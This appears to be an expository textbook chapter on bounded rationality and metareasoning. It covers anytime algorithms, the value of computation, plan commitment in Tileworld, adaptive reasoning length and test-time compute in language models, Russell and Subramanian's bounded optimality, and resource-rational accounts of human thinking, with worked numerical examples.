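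Silver and Veness used POMCP on a version of the game Battleship with about 10¹⁸ states and a partly hidden version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶. POMCP can handle problems this large because it never lists the states. The number of simulations it needs depends on how hard the decision is rather than on how many states there are.

### Problem sizes and planning times

More recent planners run many simulations at once. This is difficult with POMCP's selection rule, because each choice depends on the results of earlier simulations. VOPP, the planner in *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati, 2025), avoids this by choosing simulated actions at random, with higher probabilities for those that have done well so far. It can therefore run up to 60,000 simulations in parallel on a graphics processor.

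They compared it with three other planners on a laptop. In one test, two robots had to find and collect the good rocks among 20 on a 20-by-20 grid. This problem has 625 joint actions and about 170 billion states. The table shows the average discounted reward over 200 runs for different amounts of planning time per step.

| Planner | 0.01 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOPP | 31.1 | 53.3 | 58.8 |
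| HyP-DESPOT | 14.3 | 22.3 | 47.9 |
| DESPOT | 10.4 | 19.1 | 20.9 |
| POMCP | −588.3 | −5.9 | 6.7 |

POMCP probably scored so poorly at 0.01 seconds per step because there are many actions and it tries each one once before repeating any. Even with 10 seconds per step, POMCP averaged only 10.3 and DESPOT 27.9, both less than VOPP scored with 0.01 seconds. Part of VOPP's advantage comes from hardware, because POMCP and DESPOT used only the laptop's main processor. HyP-DESPOT also used the graphics processor, so it is a fairer comparison. VOPP did better with 0.05 seconds per step than HyP-DESPOT did with 1 second.

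In another test, a robot had to cross a partly unknown map with about 4 × 10³⁹ possible states. VOPP reached the goal in 94% of runs, HyP-DESPOT in 77%, DESPOT in 75% and POMCP in 21%. Hoerger and colleagues also ran VOPP on a larger version of the rock problem, with 50 rocks, 3,025 joint actions and about 7 × 10²¹ states. With one second per step, the robots collected 84% of the good rocks and 5% of the bad ones. The other planners' programs crashed on problems of this size.

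In all these tests the planner had an accurate simulator, which isn't available for most real environments. *VOiLA* describes a planner that uses learned models instead, and notes that older planners make poor use of such models because they run their simulations one after another. The scores also compare the planners only with one another, so they don't show how close VOPP comes to the best possible policy, which exact methods can't compute for problems this large.

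## When to stop thinking, and when to think again

In the planner tests above, researchers set each program's thinking time in advance. An agent acting by itself must also decide how long to think. More thought may lead to a better choice, but in the meantime deliveries run late, opportunities disappear, and the facts the agent started from may change.

### Anytime algorithms

An anytime algorithm is a procedure that can stop at any moment and gives better answers the longer it runs. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term in the late 1980s, and Eric Horvitz developed similar ideas at about the same time. In *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, Schut and Wooldridge list three requirements: the agent can pause and resume the procedure with almost no overhead, the procedure has an answer whenever it stops, and the answers improve steadily with time. POMCP meets the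 second requirement because it can always return the action with the highest average return so far.

Boddy and Dean studied a robot courier that has to deliver packages to several places. The robot starts with any route, tries random changes, and keeps those that make the route shorter. It can set off whenever it likes with the best route so far. Suppose its progress is as follows:

| Minutes of thought | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
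|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes needed for the best route so far | 60 | 50 | 46 | 44.5 | 44 |
| Total minutes until the last delivery | 60 | 51 | 48 | 47.5 | 48 |

The robot should set off after three minutes, because a fourth minute of thought would save only half a minute of travel. To predict this, it needs a record of how quickly its routes usually improve, which researchers call a performance profile.

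More thinking also has to improve a plan's actual results, not only its predicted ones. In Tian and colleagues' room task, the planner predicted better results when it searched longer, but its plans failed more often. An agent that relied on those predictions would have kept thinking long after it should have stopped.

### The value of computation

The value of a computation is the expected gain from a possibly changed choice, less the cost of the delay. If *r* is a possible result of the computation, and EU(a | r) is what the agent would then estimate action *a* to be worth,

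VOC = Σ P(r) maxₐ EU(a | r) − maxₐ EU(a) − cost of delay

Apart from the last term, this is the formula for the value of information, with the results of thinking in place of observations. A perfectly logical agent would already know those results, but a real agent has to treat its future conclusions as uncertain. It can estimate their probabilities from how much similar calculations have changed its mind in the past.

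In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald used this approach to decide which positions a game-playing program should examine next. Schut and Wooldridge describe the general procedure in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*. The agent always has a default action, the one that currently looks best. If any computation has a positive value, the agent performs the most valuable one and may revise its default. Otherwise it takes the default action.

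Suppose a delivery robot estimates that a bridge route is worth 10 and a tunnel route 8. It can simulate one of the routes for another second, but the delay would reduce its payoff by 0.3. In each row of the table, the two possible new estimates are equally likely.

| Possible new estimates | Effect on the choice | Value of computation |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel 9 or 7 | Takes the bridge either way | −0.3 |
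| Tunnel 11 or 5 | Switches to the tunnel at 11, gaining 1 | 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.2 |
| Bridge 11 or 9 | Takes the bridge either way | −0.3 |
| Bridge 13 or 7 | Switches to the tunnel at 7, gaining 1 | 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.2 |

Thinking is worthwhile only if it could change the choice. The robot was already going to take the bridge, so finding out that the bridge is worth 13 would be good news but wouldn't change what it does. The last simulation is worthwhile only because it might show that the bridge is worse than the tunnel.

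The calculation also assumes that the new estimates are better than the old ones. Suppose the tunnel is really worth 8, and the simulation moves the estimate to 11 or 5 purely by chance. The robot then takes the tunnel half the time and loses 2 points whenever it does. It expected to gain 0.2 by thinking, but it loses 1.3 on average, including the delay.

### Looking one thought ahead

A computation may be useful mainly because of what the agent could work out next. Calculating its value exactly therefore requires considering every series of computations that might follow. Russell and Wefald avoided this with the single-step assumption, which treats each computation as if it were the last before the agent acts.

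This shortcut can make an agent stop too early. Suppose each second of simulation raises or lowers the tunnel's estimate by 1.5, with equal probability, and subtracts 0.05 points from the robot's score. After one second the estimate will be 9.5 or 6.5. Both are below the bridge's 10, so the robot would still choose the bridge. The shortcut therefore treats thinking as useless, and the robot stops. But if the estimate rises to 9.5, another second has an even chance of raising it to 11. A robot that continues only after a rise has a one in four chance of gaining 1 point and thinks for 1.5 seconds on average, so it does better than a robot that never starts by an average of 0.25 − 0.075 = 0.175 points. An agent at the tiger's doors makes the same mistake if it refuses to listen because one report can't justify opening a door.

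If one more step of thinking is worth the delay, the agent should take it, because it can still stop afterwards. The shortcut of looking only one step ahead therefore doesn't make an agent keep thinking when it should stop.

Russell and Wefald showed that the single-step assumption is untenable in general, but it worked well in the board game Othello. Their program soundly beat a standard search program that judged positions in the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions. *Learning to select computations* describes a program that instead learns from experience when to continue. The paper reports near-optimal results on deciding when to stop, choosing between several actions, and planning. The learned rule did significantly better on these problems than a rule based on the single-step assumption. Another rule, which considers several computations but only about one option at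 a time, did as well as the learned rule at choosing between actions, but it can't be applied directly to planning.

### Deciding how long to decide

Deciding whether to think further also takes thought. If the robot calculates the value of another second of simulation, it could also consider whether that calculation is worthwhile, and so on without end. An agent could instead try to solve the whole problem exactly, treating its current estimates as states and its possible computations as actions, but finding the best way to think is then usually harder than the original decision.

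In practice, an agent avoids an endless regress of thinking about whether to think by using a rule that it applies without asking whether to apply it. Applying the rule has to take much less time than the thinking it controls. If checking whether another second of simulation is worthwhile takes 0.01 seconds, 20 checks take 0.2 seconds, so they save time overall if they prevent one useless second of simulation.

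One way to get such a rule is to work it out or learn it beforehand, when time is less scarce. Another is to offer the agent fewer choices. Schut and Wooldridge consider only one computation, reconsidering the current plan, so their agent compares just two options at each step. A designer can also compare whole programs, including their stopping rules, by how well they perform on average.

An agent that follows a stopping rule can't show at the time that the rule is the best one available. This is a problem only if a rational agent must justify every step of its own reasoning. I. J. Good described a "type II" rationality, which maximises expected utility after allowing for the time and effort that deliberation takes. An agent that tried to justify every step would never act, so it would do badly by that standard.

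### When the world moves during thought

So far, each second of delay has reduced a plan's value by a fixed amount. But in a changing world, a plan may also be out of date by the time the agent finds it. Suppose the agent can find a plan worth 6 points after one second of thought, 9 after three or 10 after six. Each second, there is a 10% chance of a change that makes the plan useless. The plan's expected value is then 5.4 after one second, 6.6 after three and 5.3 after six, so the agent should think for three seconds. If the chance of a change is 30% per second, the expected values are 4.2, 3.1 and 1.2, so the agent should act after one second.

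An agent can also think while it acts. *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution* considers how many steps of a plan the agent should commit to before it has finished planning. Committing to several steps gives it time to plan further ahead while it carries them out, but it can't use what it discovers to change those steps. Most existing methods use a rule fixed at design time. In one, the agent always commits to a single action, while in others it commits to the entire path to the most promising state it has found. The agent can instead decide during planning, with the option to stay put and think.

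Thinking early can also mean thinking before the evidence is complete. Zhang (2026), in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, gives the example of a reader who must count the points Dallas scored in the first quarter of a game. A reader who knows the question in advance can keep a tally while reading the sports report. If the question comes at the end, the reader has to prepare for many possible questions, guess which one is coming, or wait.

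Zhang turns this into a scheduling problem. Four blocks of evidence arrive at 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds, the input ends at 4 seconds, and the answer is due at 4.5. A single processor can do at most 3.5 seconds of work. Tallying the evidence for a known question takes 0.25 seconds per block, while building a general index that can answer any question takes 0.75 seconds per block. Guessing the question, checking the guess once the real question arrives, and writing the answer each take 0.25 seconds. Writing can't start before the input ends.

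| Strategy when the question arrives at 4 seconds | Answer ready | Total work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, then tally | 5.25 s | 1.25 s |
| Build a general index | 4.25 s | 3.25 s |
| Guess the question and tally, if the guess is right | 4.50 s | 1.75 s |
| Guess the question and tally, if the guess is wrong | 5.50 s | 2.75 s |

The index is complete at 3.75 seconds, so the answer is always on time. A correct guess gives an answer just in time, but after a wrong one the processor has to redo all four tallies and finishes late. If the guess is right 60% of the time, guessing meets the deadline only 60% of the time.

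The best strategy depends on the work limit and the deadline. If the processor can do only 2.75 seconds of work, the index takes too much work, and guessing is the only strategy in the table that is ever on time. If the deadline moves to 5.25 seconds, the agent can wait for the question, which takes the least work. The figures are invented, and Zhang notes that a partial index or a mixture of strategies might do better.

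A wrong guess may also be harder to undo than in this example. If an agent has already used a false assumption in a summary, deleting the assumption from its notes doesn't correct the summary. Zhang argues that an agent should include the time needed for such repairs when it decides whether to start early.

### Keeping a plan to save thought

An agent that replanned after every observation would spend much of its time confirming what it had already decided. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argue that one of the main purposes of a plan is to limit further thinking. Someone who has decided to buy a book at the bookstore still has to work out how to get there and how to pay, but no longer needs to compare everything else they could do that day. They can ignore options that conflict with the plan and leave details, such as which credit card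 to use, until later.

In Bratman and colleagues' design, a filter discards any new option incompatible with the agent's plans. An override checks for signs that an option may be important enough to consider anyway. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders its plan because of an incompatible option, and bold when it carries on. Their example is Rosie, a robot that goes to fix a computer terminal with a blank screen and plans to replace the picture tube.

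| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, because this is much cheaper |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, because repair is only slightly better and the comparison takes a long time |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it as planned | No, because the plan stays the same |
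| There is a spare tube on site, but it is worse than Rosie's | Carries on | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better and easy to compare | Carries on | No |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would take time from important work | Carries on | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie uses the worse tube and is still right not to think about it. A well-designed agent will therefore sometimes take an action it would have rejected if it had considered the alternatives.

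A useful filter has to be quicker than deliberation, so it will make mistakes. If it let through only the options that Rosie should adopt, Rosie would have nothing left to deliberate about. A stricter filter saves time but causes Rosie to miss more opportunities. If picture tubes are very expensive, Rosie should usually reconsider before replacing one, even though some of that thinking will be wasted.

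How often an agent should reconsider its plans depends partly on how fast its world changes. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) compared bold agents, which finished a plan before reconsidering it, with cautious agents, which reconsidered at every opportunity. They tested both in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by carrying tiles to holes, and where objects appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter can choose. They found that commitment can improve performance.

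Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated and extended the work in a more complicated Tileworld, where the agent also needed fuel and scored more for tiles of the right shape. It tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of each combination. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed at every rate, though the difference was not enormous.

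| Rate of change | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-statistic for the advantage of commitment | 1.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 3.2 | 0.7 |

The t-statistic is the difference between the average scores divided by its standard error, so it measures how clear the advantage was rather than how large. At the slowest and fastest rates of change, the difference could easily have been due to chance. The size of the advantage also rose with the rate of change and then fell.

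Pollack explains this by two opposing effects. In a slow world, the agent has few new options to filter out and plenty of time to consider them, so commitment saves little. As the world speeds up, thinking about every change takes more of the available time. But in a very fast world, the agent can complete only a few of its possible tasks, so missing a good one matters more.

An agent can calculate at each step whether reconsidering is worth the delay, instead of fixing its level of commitment in advance. Schut and Wooldridge built such an agent using Russell and Wefald's method, and report that it outperformed agents with fixed policies in Tileworld. However, they gave it the probabilities that determine how its world changes, which most agents would have to learn.

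### How long a language model should reason

Reasoning models are language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Every token they write, usually a word or part of a word, adds delay and cost. They often reason at length about problems they could have solved quickly.

Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model to choose how long to reason. The model starts each response to a mathematics problem by choosing whether to answer as quickly as possible, reason briefly, or reason at length. This choice takes almost no time because the model learned how to make it during training.

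During training, a correct answer earned up to 1.3 points in the quickest mode, up to 1.2 in the brief mode and exactly 1 in the long mode. In the two shorter modes, the reward fell as the response grew, so the quickest mode gave the highest reward for correct responses of up to about 800 tokens, the brief mode for about 800 to 3,000, and the long mode for anything longer. Wrong answers earned nothing. An answer also counted as wrong if it came after 1,024 tokens in the quickest mode or 3,000 in the brief one, which stopped the model from choosing a short mode and then reasoning at length.

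On 500 test problems, training cut the average response from 4,796 tokens to 2,811 (41%), while accuracy fell only from 0.796 to 0.782. The model used the quickest mode mostly for easy problems and the long mode mostly for hard ones. Kassenaar and colleagues also trained models that always used the same mode. Judging by their results, a fixed mode would need 27% more tokens to match the adaptive model's accuracy.

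The savings depended on the problems. The model used 76% fewer tokens than the original on primary-school word problems, but only 12% fewer on problems from a difficult competition, nearly all of which needed long reasoning. An earlier version with two modes failed on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both levels of difficulty, and further reasoning didn't fix the failed attempts. The choice of mode therefore rarely affected the result, and the model soon used one mode for every puzzle.

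### Sharing a budget among questions

An agent with several questions and limited time to think has to divide that time among them. Boddy and Dean's method for anytime algorithms gives each successive slice of time to the task that would gain most from it. They proved that this is optimal if the tasks are independent and a task gains no more from each extra slice than from the one before.

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply a similar idea to language models. A model answers each question 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, and the most common answer wins. To keep the average number of attempts within a budget, they set a price λ per attempt and choose the number *b* that maximises

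accuracy(b) − λb

Suppose one question has a 95% chance of a correct answer with one attempt and 96% with eight, a second has 50% and 80%, and a third has 5% either way. With a penalty of 0.01 per attempt, the second question should get eight attempts, since 0.80 − 0.08 is more than 0.50 − 0.01, and the others should get one each. With a penalty of 0.05, all three should get one. Raising the penalty never increases the total number of attempts, so it is easy to find a penalty that fits the budget.

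This requires knowing how accuracy improves with more attempts, which nobody knows for a new question. Zhai and colleagues measured it on past questions by collecting 48 answers to each, and trained a simple classifier to predict the best number of attempts from features such as a question's length and the numbers in it. Both the ideal allocation and the classifier's gave few attempts to easy or hopeless questions, and most of the extra attempts to questions of medium difficulty.

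With an average budget of three attempts per question, the method raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on competition mathematics to 57.5%, from 51.7% when every question got the same number of attempts. This comparison overstates the gain, because three was not a permitted number and the uniform method used only two attempts. A second attempt adds nothing to a majority vote, since two different answers tie. Random allocation is a fairer comparison. It scored 53.4% with an average of 2.98 attempts, while the new method used 2.73. Allocating attempts with advance knowledge of each question's accuracy would have scored 58.6%.

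Reasoning models don't seem to divide a budget this way on their own. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each exam had a single token budget, which the prompt stated along with each question's point value. The models could answer the questions in any order and skip some. Five were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other two were preview versions of DeepSeek-V4.

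The models mostly worked through the questions in the order they appeared. The correlation between a question's position and when the model worked on it averaged 0.68, where 1 means exactly the same order. The models also put less effort into later questions, especially in long exams. In 20-question exams, effort had a correlation of −0.48 with a question's position and only 0.11 with its points. As the exams grew from 5 to 20 questions, the share of questions that the open models seriously attempted fell from 80% to 40%.

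Fan and colleagues also estimated which questions offered the most points per token, by letting each model solve every question separately with a large budget. In one set of ten-question exams, the models attempted the best questions no more often than chance would predict. They used about 32% of their tokens on questions they got wrong even with the large budget.

Asking the models to plan how to use their budget helped them reach more questions. On 20-question exams, the open models attempted 54% of the questions, up from 40%. But planning didn't make the models favour the more valuable questions, and they still worked largely in the order given. The two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower, out of 100, when the hardest, least valuable questions came first than when the easiest, most valuable ones did.

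These results may not apply to the strongest current models, since Fan and colleagues tested none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The prompt also gave no running count of the tokens used, which would make it harder for any model to pace itself. Still, on long exams (20 questions), every model scored higher when it answered each question separately with one twentieth of the budget. The average gain was 5 points, part of which may have come from seeing one question at a time instead of all 20 together.

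## The best program for a limited machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian defined a standard of rationality called bounded optimality, which compares whole programs, including their stopping rules. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program its machine could run would do better on average.

### Four standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian compare bounded optimality with three older standards, using chess as an example.

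| Standard | What it requires | In tournament chess |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | At every moment, the action with the highest expected utility given what the agent has observed | The best move, with no delay |
| Calculative rationality | Eventually, the action that was best when the agent started thinking | The best move, however long it takes |
| Metalevel rationality | For each decision, the series of computations that leads to the best result, allowing for the time they take | The best search that fits the time limit |
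| Bounded optimality | The program with the best average result among those the machine can run | The program that scores the most points on this computer |

No real computer can be perfectly rational at chess, because choosing a move takes time. A program can be calculatively rational, since it can follow every line of play to the end of the game. But the search might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and the program would lose on time because its search does not account for the clock.

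A metalevel-rational program would examine whichever positions lead to the best move it can find in time. This is Good's "type II" rationality applied to one decision. But working out which positions to examine can be harder than choosing a move, and it uses up some of the time available for choosing one. Approximations such as Russell and Wefald's method for estimating the value of a computation are useful, but there is no reason to think they are the best possible.

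Bounded optimality is always achievable in principle, because a finite machine can run only finitely many programs. A computer with eight megabytes of memory has 2²⁶ bits, so it can hold 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of these programs can't play legal chess, but at least one has the highest expected score under tournament conditions, although Russell and Subramanian did not know which one.

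### Judging programs instead of acts

An agent function gives an action for every sequence of observations the agent might have received. It is like a policy, except that it covers every moment, including those when the agent is still thinking and does nothing.

The machine runs an agent program. At each time step, it takes the latest observation and the program's stored data, performs a limited number of operations, updates the data and produces an action, which may be to do nothing. Running the program produces an agent function. A function is feasible for a machine if some program produces it on that machine. Feasibility is stricter than computability because each action must be ready on time. For example, a function that always gives the best chess move is computable, but it isn't feasible on a machine too slow to find that move in the time allowed.

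Let V be the expected utility over **E**, the environments the designer expects, weighted by their probabilities. A perfectly rational agent has the best of all agent functions:

f_opt = argmax V(f, **E**), over every agent function f

A bounded-optimal agent has the best of the programs that its machine M can run:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over every program l that M can run

Here "argmax" means whichever choice gives the highest value.

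In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), Russell argues that when an agent can't calculate what it should do, the question of what it should do has no answer. One can only ask how to set the agent up so that it does best on average. For any single chess position, the best program just stores the right move. A program that plays whole games has no room to store a move for every position, so it needs a general method, and even the best general method will sometimes play a bad move. Another program would have played a better move in that position but would not have scored more points overall.

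Limits on a machine can also change which behaviour is best. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. If unlimited players repeat the game for a known number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to betray in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Neyman that a largely cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are finite-state controllers that are not too large. For example, a controller with fewer states than there are rounds can't count to the last round, so it can't wait until then to betray.

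### Deadlines and performance profiles

Russell and Subramanian found bounded-optimal programs for a simple machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The machine jams if it hasn't chosen a bin before the next letter arrives. It can run several procedures, such as neural networks of different sizes, one after another. When it has to act, it follows the recommendation of the best procedure it has completed. A procedure's quality is the expected utility of following its recommendation.

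Suppose there are three procedures: a quick one (quality 0.2, 2 seconds), a medium one (0.5, 5 seconds) and a slow one (0.7, 7 seconds).

If the deadline is fixed and known, the machine should run only the best procedure that can finish in time. With six seconds, that is the medium procedure. Running the quick one first would leave too little time to finish the medium one.

If there is no deadline but each second of running time reduces the value of the result by the same amount, the machine should run the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting that loss. At a loss of 0.05 per second, the quick procedure is worth 0.1, the medium one 0.25 and the slow one 0.35, so the slow one is best. Because all three provide 0.1 of quality per second, this is true for any loss below 0.1 per second. Above that, none of them is worth running.

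If the deadline is uncertain, it can help to have an early answer ready. A program's performance profile gives the quality of its answer if it has to stop at time *t*. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten seconds, the program's value is the average of its profile over those ten seconds.

| Order | Quality of the answer available | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Quick, medium, slow | 0 until 2 s, 0.2 until 7 s, then 0.5 | 0.25 |
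| Medium first | 0 until 5 s, then 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slow first | 0 until 7 s, then 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Quick, slow | 0 until 2 s, 0.2 until 9 s, then 0.7 | 0.21 |

The first value is (5 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.25. The slow procedure adds nothing in that order because it would finish after 14 seconds. Running the quick procedure before the medium one gives an early answer but delays the better one, and here the two effects cancel. If the quick procedure took only one second, running it first would raise the value from 0.25 to 0.30.

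Russell and Subramanian prove that at least one best program runs its procedures in order of increasing quality, which makes a best program much easier to find. With 40 procedures that take 1 to 40 seconds, about a trillion sequences follow this order, but a method like Bellman's needs at most about 1.3 million comparisons.

They tested this in a simulation with 40 networks, where a network that ran for *t* seconds had an accuracy of 1 − e^(−0.9t). The best sequence and the best single network both reached their highest performance when a letter arrived every ten seconds on average. At that rate, the sequence did about 7% better than the single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became less regular.

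### Allowing for a faster machine

A small change to the machine can change which program is best. With a deadline of 6.8 seconds, the machine should run the medium procedure, but if it were 3% faster, it should run the slow one. A proof about one machine may therefore not apply to a slightly different one. When computer scientists compare algorithms, they avoid a similar problem by ignoring constant factors in running time.

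Russell and Subramanian therefore introduced a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program *l* meets it if there is some number *k* such that, in all sufficiently complex environments,

V\*(l, kM, n) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n) for every program l′

Here V\* is a program's lowest value across all environments of complexity *n*, and kM is a machine *k* times as fast as M. The program can match any rival's worst case if it runs on a faster machine.

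A single program can meet this weaker standard under many kinds of time pressure. It runs the best procedure for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, then four, eight and so on. With the three procedures above, it does nothing, runs the quick one twice, and then runs the slow one. On a machine four times as fast, it reaches a quality of 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. With the uncertain ten-second deadline, it is worth 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine. The best program for the faster machine and this deadline would be worth only slightly more, at 0.58.

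The definition allows *k* to be any fixed number, so a program that needs a machine a million times as fast could qualify. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that the result is not useful if *k* is enormous.

### Objections to bounded optimality

Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, cites work showing that finding the best program is often at least as hard as the task the program is meant to solve, and that evolution faces the same difficulty. An agent that tried to optimise its own thinking would also face the endless regress described earlier. Icard replies that bounded optimality is a standard for judging an agent from outside, so the agent doesn't have to calculate the best program or even aim for it. A designer can do the search in advance on a larger machine. Icard's reply stops the regress, but it doesn't make the search easier. When nobody can find the best program, one can still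 test which of two programs does better, but can't measure how far the better one falls short of the best.

The best program also depends on which environments the designer expects. Suppose a designer expects a deadline within ten seconds and installs the quick and medium procedures. If the deadline is actually equally likely to fall at any time within 20 seconds, that program is worth 0.375, while the slow procedure alone would be worth 0.455. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that calling an AI system general likewise requires specifying a distribution of tasks and a resource budget.

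Perfect rationality has the same weakness, since it also averages over the environments the designer expects. But an unlimited agent can consider a huge range of environments and let the evidence correct its starting probabilities, while a small program may not have enough memory to do this. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes the extreme case, a theoretical agent called AIXI. It considers every computable environment and gives a weight of 2^(−ℓ) to each environment program that is ℓ bits long, so each extra bit halves the weight. But AIXI ignores the agent's own computation, so it doesn't help a designer choose a program for a real machine.

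A third objection is that people may not be able to understand the best program. Russell and Subramanian accept that it "may be neither elegant nor illuminating". They care that such a program exists and that there is a way to reach it. For the mail sorter, a proof about the construction method guarantees the result, so nobody has to inspect the program. Without a proof, designers must rely on tests, and a program that passes every test may still fail in an environment they didn't try. Designers could consider only programs that people can understand, but this might exclude the best ones.

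### Satisficing and resource rationality

Simon's satisficing agent also follows a manageable procedure. It stops at the first option that meets its aspiration level instead of looking for the best one. According to *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026), Simon later shifted his attention from whether an outcome is optimal to whether the process that produces it is feasible. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes Simon's ideas as a foundation for today's AI agents, which also must settle for actions that seem adequate.

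Satisficing fixes the form of the program and leaves only the aspiration level to choose. Bounded optimality compares programs of every form, and a satisficing program may be the best. Russell and Subramanian's all-purpose program needs an aspiration level when time spent thinking has a downside but there is no deadline, because otherwise it would have no rule for when to stop. Simon, however, doubted that people solve any such optimisation problem when they think, and expected their solutions to hard problems to be somewhat arbitrary.

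In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), the psychologists Lieder and Griffiths propose explaining human thinking as the best use of limited mental resources, an approach known as resource rationality. They judge a way of thinking by the expected utility of its results minus the value of the time and effort it takes.

Lieder's *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* describes an experiment in which people chose between several gambles whose payoffs were hidden until they looked. Processing each payoff had a cost equivalent to $0.01, and the highest possible payoff was $0.25. In some versions, one outcome was much more likely than the others. For these versions, an automatic search for the best strategy found a satisficing rule: check what the gambles pay for the most likely outcome, one gamble at a time, and take the first that pays at least about $0.16. Another gamble could then pay at most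 about nine cents more for that outcome, and might well pay less.

People used this rule very often in the versions of the task where it was best. But on average across versions, their decisions were at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been. People therefore seem to adapt their strategies to the problem without quite finding the best ones.

Lieder also uses resource rationality to explain anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to stay too close to a number they have just considered. Suppose someone starts 100 units from the right answer, and each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining error. If making an adjustment is as bad as five units of error, they should stop when they are 21 units away. If it is as bad as ten, they should stop at 41. Lieder's model is more complicated, but it also predicts that anchoring increases when the penalty for taking time is larger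 and decreases when the penalty for errors is larger. Two experiments confirmed both predictions.

Such explanations depend on researchers' assumptions about how much utility an agent loses by using resources, and researchers can revise those assumptions when a prediction fails. Icard points out that they usually have to apply the same conversion between resources and utility to every strategy, which makes it harder to explain away whatever behaviour they find. Musslick and Masís, in *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality*, raise a more basic problem, which is that psychologists don't agree on what the mind's limits are. The brain has billions of neurons working in parallel, yet people can't follow two conversations at once. This may be because both conversations need the same language areas, and sharing them may make language quicker to learn. Practice can also change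 a person's limits, so the machine in the definition of bounded optimality is not fixed. An agent may do best by using some of its time now to improve what it can do later.

### Does training find the best program?

Training a neural network resembles a search for a bounded-optimal program. The network's design corresponds to the fixed machine, and its weights to the program. Training adjusts the weights to improve average performance on a distribution of tasks.

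Russell and Subramanian proved that learning can come close to the best program for their mail sorter. If every learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and every estimate of a procedure's quality is within ε_q of the true value, the resulting program falls short of the best by at most ε + 2ε_q. Some kinds of procedure have learning methods that achieve this with high probability, but there is no comparable guarantee for training a large network.

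van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that learning can't produce human-like intelligence in any practical amount of time. They consider a learner that sees examples of situations and human responses, and has to find a program of limited length that responds acceptably more often than chance. They prove that no efficient method can do this for every distribution of examples, given standard assumptions about complexity.

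Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof covers any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, while human behaviour is highly structured. The same argument would imply that a network can't learn to classify the photographs in the standard ImageNet collection, but networks had done this by 2012. Guerzhoy's reply is convincing, but it doesn't prove that learning human-like behaviour is easy. Like the complexity results for planning, the proof concerns only the worst case.

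Experiments with small networks show more directly what training produces. For *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on mixtures of tasks. In one test, each task was an urn with its own proportions of different balls. The network saw a series of balls from one urn and had to predict the next.

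There are two good ways to predict which type of ball will be drawn next from an urn. A memorising predictor works out which of the training urns the balls probably came from. A generalising predictor allows for any proportions and relies mainly on how often each type has appeared so far. Memorising predicts better for the training urns, but generalising works better for new ones.

The networks usually behaved like one of these predictors or a mixture of the two. Wurgaft and colleagues modelled the odds of memorising with

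log odds = γN^(1−α) × (memorising's advantage in accuracy) − (its extra complexity)

where N is the amount of training, and α and γ are constants. Complexity depends on how much information it takes to describe the predictor, and a third constant controls how heavily it counts. With just these three constants fitted to each setting, the model's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.97 with the networks' predictions in the urn task. It did about as well on the other two types of task, linear regression and classification.

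At first, networks trained on a moderate number of urns generalised, because generalising is simpler, but with longer training they memorised the urns. With more urns, the switch to memorising took much longer. Wider networks memorised more, as one would expect if the best program depends on the machine. The networks therefore moved towards the best program for their training tasks, even when this made them worse at new ones. A designer who wants a network to handle new tasks needs to train it on enough different tasks.

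These were small networks on simple tasks, where two predictors explained most of the behaviour. Their training also didn't penalise computation. Kassenaar and colleagues' reasoning model is closer to the mail sorter that is penalised for every second it takes, because its training favoured short correct answers.
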